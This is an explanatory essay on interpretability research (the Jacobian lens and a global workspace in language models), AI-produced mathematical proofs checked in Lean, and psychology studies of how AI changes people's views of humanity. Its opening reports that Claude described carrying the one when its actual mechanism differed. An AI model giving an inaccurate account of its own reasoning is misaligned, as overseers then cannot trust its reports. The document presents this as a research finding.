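Interpretability researchers try to work out the mechanisms inside trained models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. Its explanation came from human writing and did not match its own mechanism.

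This is a real discovery about a mechanism nobody designed. But the researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model did.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, presented a way to find concepts that a model is using but has not put into words. A language model processes each token through a series of layers. Each layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, and the last list determines the next token. The researchers measured how a small change in the activations at one layer would change the final activations, both for the current token and for later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts:

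J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

They could then estimate which words the activations at that layer, h, tend to make the model produce:

word scores ≈ W × J × h

Here W is the model's table for turning final activations into word scores, and the formula leaves out a rescaling step. Averaging separates a concept the model could express in many situations from a word it happens to be about to produce. This tool is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and the part of the activations it picks out is called the J-space.

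Researchers gave Claude the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" to complete. The J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced only the "spider" component with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

This is much better evidence than disabling a component, because the researchers predicted which new answer the model would give. They also considered whether the "spider" component might just contain the number 8. If it did, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should have worked at the same depth in the network. Swapping the animals worked earlier in the network, so the model seems to identify the animal first and then use it to find the number.

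The J-lens also showed the steps of a calculation. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and then 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers. In a rhyming couplet, the model had planned to end a line with "fight" before writing it. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had affected the word before it.

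| What the researchers swapped | Trials | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| An unspoken step, in Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50 | 54% |
| An unspoken step, in Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 | 50 | 70% |
| A country, month, animal or number, in 16 kinds of question | 192 | 40% |
| The same, at double strength | 192 | 53% |

### How much of a model this explains

The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations, but this doesn't measure how much behaviour it explains, because a small component can have a large effect. In one test with 90 questions, the researchers split the model's representation of an unspoken step into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it. Swapping the part inside changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the part outside. When the researchers kept the relevant part of the J-space fixed,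 swapping the part outside worked only 6% of the time.

Much of what a model does hardly involves the J-space. Researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Broader suppression of the J-space reduced accuracy to near zero on questions with an unspoken step, but hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions or judgements of grammar. Accuracy on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in the J-space.

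So the method explains part of how a model reasons and very little of how it produces fluent language. Even for reasoning, it mostly identifies intermediate results. Knowing that "spider" comes before "8" doesn't explain how the network got from "spins webs" to "spider". The J-lens also covers only concepts that match a single token, and it finds almost nothing readable in the first third of the network, though there may be nothing there to find.

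Anthropic's researchers were studying their own company's models, so outside checks matter. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. This shows that the technique isn't specific to Claude, but it is far from a full replication.

### Comparisons with the brain

If models and brains represent things in similar ways, a theory of one might help explain the other. In the usual test, people read sentences in a brain scanner, and a model processes the same sentences. Researchers fit a formula that predicts brain activity from the model's activations, then test it on sentences they held back. Because scans are noisy, they compare the result with an estimate of the best score any model could get.

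Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021) tested 43 language models in this way. On one set of scans, the best models predicted nearly 100% of the activity that could be predicted at all. But Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) found a serious problem with such scores. If researchers choose the test sentences at random, many will come from moments right next to the training sentences, when brain activity was similar because it changes slowly. A formula based only on which sentences were close together in time predicted the activity better than the language models did. With a fairer split, the length and position of a sentence accounted for everything that an untrained model had seemed to predict.

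Trained models predict some brain activity beyond this, but the resemblance may be mostly about language. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) followed models of eight sizes through training. The models' match with the brain's language areas improved as they got better at grammar, then levelled off while they kept getting better at reasoning and world knowledge. A close match is therefore weak evidence that a model thinks as people do.

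Gurnee and colleagues made a different comparison, based on global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes run unconsciously in the brain and that a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace they all share. Some neuroscientists add that information enters suddenly and either fully or not at all, so an ambiguous picture settles into one interpretation. To test for this, the researchers blended the numerical codes for two countries in 40 ordinary sentences, using 16 pairs of countries. The activations followed the proportions of the blend in the early layers, but switched sharply to one country or the other from a little over a third of the way through the network, where the J-space begins to carry meaningful content.

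This match is interesting because the theory predicted it. But in the brain, the workspace depends on signals that loop back between regions, while a model passes information through its layers in one direction for each token. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say they have no evidence of the separate specialised processes that the theory describes. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

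Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a response from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that the Anthropic team was still revising its report while discussing it with them, partly in response to their questions. Their involvement probably made the comparison more careful, but it was not an independent test.

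### Proofs that computers check before people grasp them

Mathematics is an unusually clear example of how people can know that something is true without knowing why. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a mathematician writes definitions, a statement and a series of steps, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The program doesn't check that the statement means what people think it means, so if a file defined "prime" as "odd", Lean would accept a proof that 9 is prime.

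People have usually understood a proof before translating it into Lean. Volunteers working on the prime number theorem, for example, used a "blueprint", which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a map of the proof's statements and their dependencies. But AI can produce a proof that passes Lean's check before anyone has such a map.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fell into 372 groups of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after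 releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours because of errors. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some of the unchecked proofs might contain serious errors.

Even when a proof passes a computer check, people can be confused about what was proved. OpenAI published a paper on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two did not correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs. If so, someone who understood the paper would still not understand the proof the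 computer checked.

The Riemann hypothesis is a clearer case. Loeffler and Stoll had already written a formal statement of it for Mathlib, a shared library of Lean mathematics, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). When Levent Alpöge released his proof with Claude, two independent tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement, so nobody had to trust his wording of the hypothesis. Mint reports that several separate programs then checked the steps, including two proven unable to accept an incorrect argument. This leaves very little doubt that the hypothesis is true.

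However, the proof is 17 million lines long. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish it, and would probably still not understand it. According to International Business Times, Fields Medalist James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof, and he found it slightly unsatisfying that it came from AI.

People understand parts of the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof used a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers, so he replaced the technique with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge admitted that his account of Claude's parts might make no sense.

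### What mathematicians think is missing

More than twenty Fields medallists signed a declaration against how AI companies were doing mathematics, and over 8,000 people have since supported it. Bañuelos (2026), in *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, reports that they fear a flood of true and false statements disconnected from human understanding. She also reports that Terence Tao compares learning that a problem has a solution to hearing a film spoiler, because he thinks people can no longer explore the problem as richly.

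People can sometimes build on a result without knowing how it was reached. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his own work, although he wasn't sure that anyone understood it. Nobody had yet verified the proof either, according to 72news.ru's report of his remarks, *FT* (2026). Mathematicians can use a theorem if they know what it states, but they need the proof when they want to adapt its method to a different problem.

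People can also come to understand a machine's result later. GPT-6 Astra found a proof of a conjecture on 27 September, and the mathematician Constantin Kogler and a colleague spent ten days working it out and rewriting it. Kogler considers their version much better. But many manuscripts are harder to make sense of. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found a paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University was also scathing about some of the writing, while Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release had begun a new era.

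Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, regards the Riemann proof as largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built. It does so in a strong sense, since the code depends directly only on Mathlib, and every definition and step can be expressed in concepts that mathematicians already had. Yet they may need new concepts to grasp the whole, much as a reader who knows every word of a long contract might need the idea of a "loan" to see its purpose. So "intelligible in existing concepts" can mean that people could write something out in those concepts, or that they could understand it using them.

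A human-level machine would be a harder case than the Riemann proof. Researchers could also write out everything it does as ordinary arithmetic, but they have no agreed formal definition of intelligence, so no program could certify that the machine has it. And checking a model's proof doesn't explain how the model found it.

### What each outcome would mean for people's worldview

If researchers explained a human-level machine with existing concepts, they would confirm the stronger version of the extension view. The J-space is modest evidence that this could happen, because neuroscientists had proposed a workspace in the brain long before anyone looked for one in a language model. The evidence is only modest because researchers who look for a familiar pattern are more likely to find it than an unfamiliar one.

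Explaining a human-level machine might require new concepts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a task as automatic for a model if it doesn't need the J-space, though they note that this only partly matches what is automatic for people. If such a division also explained human thought better than the current one, psychologists would have to reclassify mental abilities. That would be a conceptual revolution in the science of mind, even though the machine was physical and ran on ordinary arithmetic. The revolution would come from explaining the machine, which could happen years after it was built.

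People might build a human-level machine that remains largely unexplained. It would support the premise that a physical process can produce intelligence, but not any particular account of how. Scientists would have no better theory, so by Thagard's standard they would have no good reason to replace their concepts. The displacement argument would be unaffected, because people can be surpassed by something they don't understand. AlphaGo beat professional Go players even though nobody could fully explain how its neural networks judged a position. Rees's argument about minds and things would also still apply, since it depends on what the machine can do.

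A human-level machine will probably be built before anyone can explain how it works. Developers can train a system without understanding it, and current methods explain only parts of much weaker systems. For some time, people would have to decide what the machine is from its behaviour, its makers' claims and what they already believed about minds.

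## What studies show about how people's beliefs change

People have been judging whether machines are intelligent since long before any machine came close to human level, and chess is the best-known case. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon suggested that building a successful chess machine would seem to mean reaching the core of human intellect. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it beat Kasparov in 1997. Critics objected that it had won by brute force, without understanding the game, and few people today would call a chess program intelligent.

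The AI effect is the habit of no longer calling an ability intelligent once a machine has it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, called it an "odd paradox", because AI's successes become ordinary software, and researchers are left with only the problems they haven't solved. According to a saying usually credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, AI is whatever machines can't do yet.

### Defensive shifts and justified corrections

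It can be reasonable to change one's mind about whether chess requires general intelligence. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might prefer talking about poetry to playing chess. In 1996, after Deep Blue had won a single game against Kasparov, he said he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. Chess had looked like a good test of general ability because people who play it well can also do many other things. Deep Blue could play chess and nothing else, which showed that chess was a poor test.

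A shift is defensive if people lower their opinion of an ability only because a machine now has it. One sign is a standard that they apply to machines but not to themselves. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) quotes the Stanford psychologist Benoît Monin, who answers the complaint that AI is only mimicry and pattern matching by pointing out that people also learn by imitation and rely on faulty shortcuts. It also matters when someone adopted the standard. Searle published his Chinese room argument in 1980, before language models could hold a conversation, so he did not devise it in response to them.

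Researchers can use art to test for defensiveness by keeping a picture the same and changing only who is said to have made it. *Defending humankind* (2023) reports four experiments in which 1,708 people liked the same artwork less, found it less creative and felt less awe when it was labelled as made by AI. The effect was stronger among people who believed that only humans can be creative, and the paper interprets it as people defending a shaken worldview.

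That is plausible, but someone who already believes that only humans are creative isn't being evasive when they rate an AI picture as less creative, because the rating is consistent with their belief. People also care about how things came to exist. Han van Meegeren's fake Vermeers lost most of their admirers when he confessed in 1945, although the paintings themselves hadn't changed.

### Turkle's children

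In the late 1970s, Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began studying how children talk about computers. In *The Second Self* (1984) she described children playing with electronic toys such as Merlin, which played noughts and crosses. Jean Piaget had found that children decide whether something is alive mainly by whether it moves on its own. The children Turkle studied asked about the toy's mind instead. Some argued about whether Merlin could cheat if it didn't know it was cheating.

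Many of the older children accepted that computers were smart and said people were special because they have feelings. Turkle thought the computer had replaced the animal as the thing people compare themselves with. Hong found the same shift in writing from the 1960s, which these children had probably not read.

Turkle observed and interviewed children but had no comparison group without such toys, so she couldn't show that the toys caused the change. The boundary she found, that people have feelings and machines don't, also became less clear once toys appeared to have feelings. In *Alone Together* (2011), she described children who owned Furbies and other robotic pets that seemed to need affection. Some of the children called these pets "alive enough" to be companions.

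### Which traits people call essential

Monin and Erik Santoro published the best-known experiments on this question in 2023. They started from social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group partly by contrast with other groups. If people compare themselves with AI as a new group, they might change their idea of what makes them human.

Simmons describes how the researchers listed 20 human attributes and asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. People rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for ten of them, such as using logic, using language and remembering things. It was large for the other ten, which included having a personality, being moral and feeling love. About 800 other people then read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute is to being human.

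People who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the attributes that AI seemed to lack. The researchers had also expected them to give lower ratings to the attributes that humans share with AI, but they didn't, and they still considered logic just as essential.

The full series had five studies and 5,111 participants. One experiment tested whether thinking of any non-human thing in human terms would have the same effect, and another tested whether participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In a further experiment, telling people that AI was improving was enough to produce the effect. The result held up within the series, though the same team ran every study. Santoro and Monin named it "the AI Effect", which is confusing because the term already referred to demoting what machines can do, and their participants didn't do that.

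The researchers note in their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known, and they ask whether people who now use such tools every day still feel threatened. The experiments also measured opinions just after people read something, so they can't show whether the change lasted until the next day.

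### A Chinese study that found the reverse

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found, in three experiments with 920 people in China, that people considered abilities less essential to humans when machines seemed to have them. In the first experiment, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, meaning the capacity to think and act. A second group read that robots, such as robot vacuum cleaners, were still primitive, and a third read nothing. Participants then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans).

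The average was 4.65 after reading about capable robots, 5.20 after reading about primitive ones and 5.01 after reading nothing. The gap between the two reading groups was 0.59 standard deviations, which psychologists would call a medium effect. In the second experiment, ratings for thinking and acting dropped similarly, but ratings for desires, emotions and personality stayed above 6 whatever people had read.

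Xu and colleagues think people give up the trait they share with robots because they feel the line between humans and robots is blurring. Their data only partly support this. In the second experiment, this feeling accounted for about a fifth of the effect (0.08 of 0.42 points). In the third, they manipulated the feeling directly, and ratings fell by only 0.21 points.

A more serious problem is the scale, on which participants rate whether an ability is more essential for humans or for robots. A participant who learns that robots are good at planning may move towards the middle because planning now seems essential to robots too, even if they think it is just as important to humans as before. Santoro and Monin asked only about humans and saw no drop. Xu and colleagues instead suggest that the results differ because earlier studies used traits people had long associated with machines, such as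 doing computations. Either explanation could be right, and researchers could find out by giving both questions to the same people.

Reading what a language model writes may have a different effect from reading about AI. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024), in *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, questioned people before and after showing them a model's answers. Afterwards, people gave higher ratings to their own abilities to act and to feel, but thought these abilities were less unique to humans. This is closer to giving up the idea that humans are distinctive than to defending it. However, some of the change could come from thinking about the same questions twice.

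| What researchers compared | Thinking and acting | Feeling and personality |
|---|---|---|
| Reading about AI or about trees | Just as essential to humans | More essential to humans |
| Reading about capable or primitive robots | Less essential to humans relative to robots | No change |
| Before and after seeing a model's answers | Less uniquely human | Less uniquely human |

These experiments used different questions, so the table doesn't show a single overall finding. People seem to change their view of humanity when they think about AI, but the direction of the change depends on what they see and what researchers ask.

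### Seeing people as machines

People may also change what they think of each other. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports experiments in which humanlike machines led people to see others as less human and treat them worse. It attributes this to people putting the machine and the person in one category and then judging the person by the lower standard. When the machine had abilities no human has, people contrasted the two instead, and the effect weakened.

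*LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) suggests that beliefs about thought could change in a similar way. If a language model can talk like a person, people may infer that a person thinks like a language model. Capraro considers this inference a bias and argues that chatbots make it more tempting, but the paper presents no measurements. The inference is weak because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. If many people accepted it anyway, their concept of thinking would change more than it did for anyone in Santoro and Monin's experiments, where participants only rearranged a list of important traits.

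### Automation and religion

Belief in God is a much larger part of many people's worldview than their opinion of logic. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) argue in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* that robots and AI help explain why religion has declined in many places. One of their reasons is that people pray when they are ill or short of money, and may rely less on religion if machines can solve such problems.

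The first study used surveys of about two million people in 68 countries from 2006 to 2019. In countries with many industrial robots, the share of people who called religion important in daily life fell by about 3% in a decade, while it hardly changed in countries with few robots. The pattern remained after adjusting for national income, population, mobile phones and electricity. A second study found a similar pattern in 110 American metropolitan areas.

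Countries with many robots differ from others in many ways, and these adjustments cover only some of them. They don't include education or the age of the population, for example, and religion often declines because less religious generations replace older ones. Also, most industrial robots are arms that weld or lift, and most people in the country never see them.

The third study avoids some of these problems because it followed individuals, using a New Zealand survey of 69,021 people between 2009 and 2020. People whose jobs had an AI exposure one standard deviation above average had 45% lower odds of believing in God than people in jobs with average exposure. If half of the people in jobs with average exposure believed, about 35% of those in the more exposed jobs would.

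But "AI exposure" here means how important programming is in the person's occupation. Most programmers in 2009 had nothing to do with AI, so the study mainly shows that people in programming jobs are less likely to believe in God. Less religious people may choose such jobs. Jackson and colleagues checked this by comparing people with themselves over time, using the 5,542 who had answered at least six rounds. The link remained, but when a person's exposure rose by one standard deviation, their odds of belief were only about 2% lower, which would take a 50% chance of believing down to 49.5%.

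In their fourth study, 238 workers at an Indonesian food factory reported how often they dealt with AI and, a week later, how important religion had been to them. Those who dealt with AI more often were somewhat less religious, even after adjusting for their religiousness at the start. However, the researchers asked different questions about religion each time, so they couldn't directly measure whether anyone had become less religious.

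Only the fifth study was an experiment. Jackson and colleagues had 1,371 people read about three advances in either AI or science. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale whether the reading strengthened their religious conviction and made them feel closer to God. Those who read about AI scored 0.71 points lower than those who read about science.

This doesn't show that AI weakened anyone's faith, because the study had no group that read nothing and didn't measure faith beforehand. The gap could mean that reading about science strengthened people's conviction and reading about AI didn't change it. One of the science texts explained photosynthesis, which a believer might well admire as part of creation. People could also disagree that a paragraph about ChatGPT brought them closer to God without having moved away from God.

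The five studies show a fairly consistent association between automation and weaker religious belief, but only weak evidence that automation is the cause. If automation does reduce religious belief, Jackson and colleagues emphasise the explanation that people need less supernatural help. That would be a real change of worldview, but it needn't involve any new idea about minds. An effective drug or a reliable weather forecast might have the same effect.

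### What experts and the public expect

In 2025 the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Being Human in 2035* asked technology experts how AI would affect the experience of being human over the next decade. About 300 answered, and 61% expected the change to be at least deep and meaningful. In their essays, the experts disagreed about what the change would be. Ray Schroeder, a retired university administrator, expects people to become more ethical and more concerned with others. Jonathan Grudin fears they will become like drones in an ant colony.

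These are opinions from people who chose to take part, so the percentage doesn't describe experts in general, let alone the public. The wording also leaves little room for someone who expects no change, because the question mentions people's "deepening partnership with and dependence upon AI" and asks whether this will have changed being human "for better or worse".

Representative polls choose their respondents so that the results apply to a whole population, but their questions are usually narrower. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether AI would make people better or worse at various things. For thinking creatively, 53% said worse and 16% said better. For forming meaningful relationships, 50% said worse and 5% said better. Most of the traits that Santoro and Monin's participants prized are similar to forming relationships, so many Americans apparently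 expect AI to damage what they consider most human. People can make that prediction about behavior without changing their idea of what a person is.

Pew also asked people in 25 countries that year whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Half of Americans and Italians said it did, compared with 16% of South Koreans. People might have answered with their jobs, their privacy or their children's homework in mind, so the gap doesn't show that Americans are more likely than South Koreans to feel their humanity is at stake.

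### What people think today's machines are

All this evidence is limited as a guide to how people would react to a human-level machine, because most participants probably don't think they have met one. Stone (2025), in *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, asked 529 people to rate various beings. They thought ChatGPT was better at thinking than infants, animals and robots, but not adults. They rated its capacity to feel below that of everything except robots. Whether a news story described the model in human or mechanical terms made no difference.

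People also hold machines only partly responsible for what they do. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), people considered a self-driving Tesla more responsible for harm than any other AI in the study, and about as responsible as a chimpanzee.

Answers about consciousness vary even more with the wording. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, 20% of American adults said that some existing AI was sentient. In a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, 67% of 300 Americans gave ChatGPT at least some capacity for experience. They answered on a scale that let them choose any amount, so the 67% includes people who think there is only a tiny chance that ChatGPT has experiences.

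Researchers can get around this problem by changing what people believe about machines and seeing what else changes. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) describes an experiment in which people watched a video arguing either that robots could have conscious minds or that they couldn't. Those who heard that robots could have minds felt a greater threat to human distinctiveness (5.06 versus 4.08), but they also expected to be more comfortable in a shop or restaurant staffed by robots. A threat to distinctiveness therefore doesn't have to make people hostile, which counts against the idea that AI must wound human pride. However, participants found the speaker who denied robot minds more convincing.

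A better study would record what each participant believes about the machine, including whether it is as capable as a competent adult and whether it feels anything. Researchers could vary the two separately by describing one machine that can do any job but feels nothing, and another that feels pain but can do very little. If the capable machine changed people's ideas less than the suffering one, intelligence would matter less to their worldview than most versions of the displacement argument assume.

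It would also test how people classify things, since people can change how important they rate something without changing any of their concepts. Participants could say whether the machine belongs with people, animals or tools, and what follows from its abilities. On Thagard's scale, someone has changed a concept if they used to think that only living things can have goals and now think that a program can, but not if they have only come to value kindness more than logic.

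To separate defensive shifts from justified corrections, researchers would have to ask people what a machine must do before they would call it intelligent, then ask the same people again after a machine had done it. Those who dropped their standard could say whether they had learned something new about the test or merely disliked the result. Such a study would take years, and it has to begin before the machine exists, because people are poor at remembering what they used to believe.
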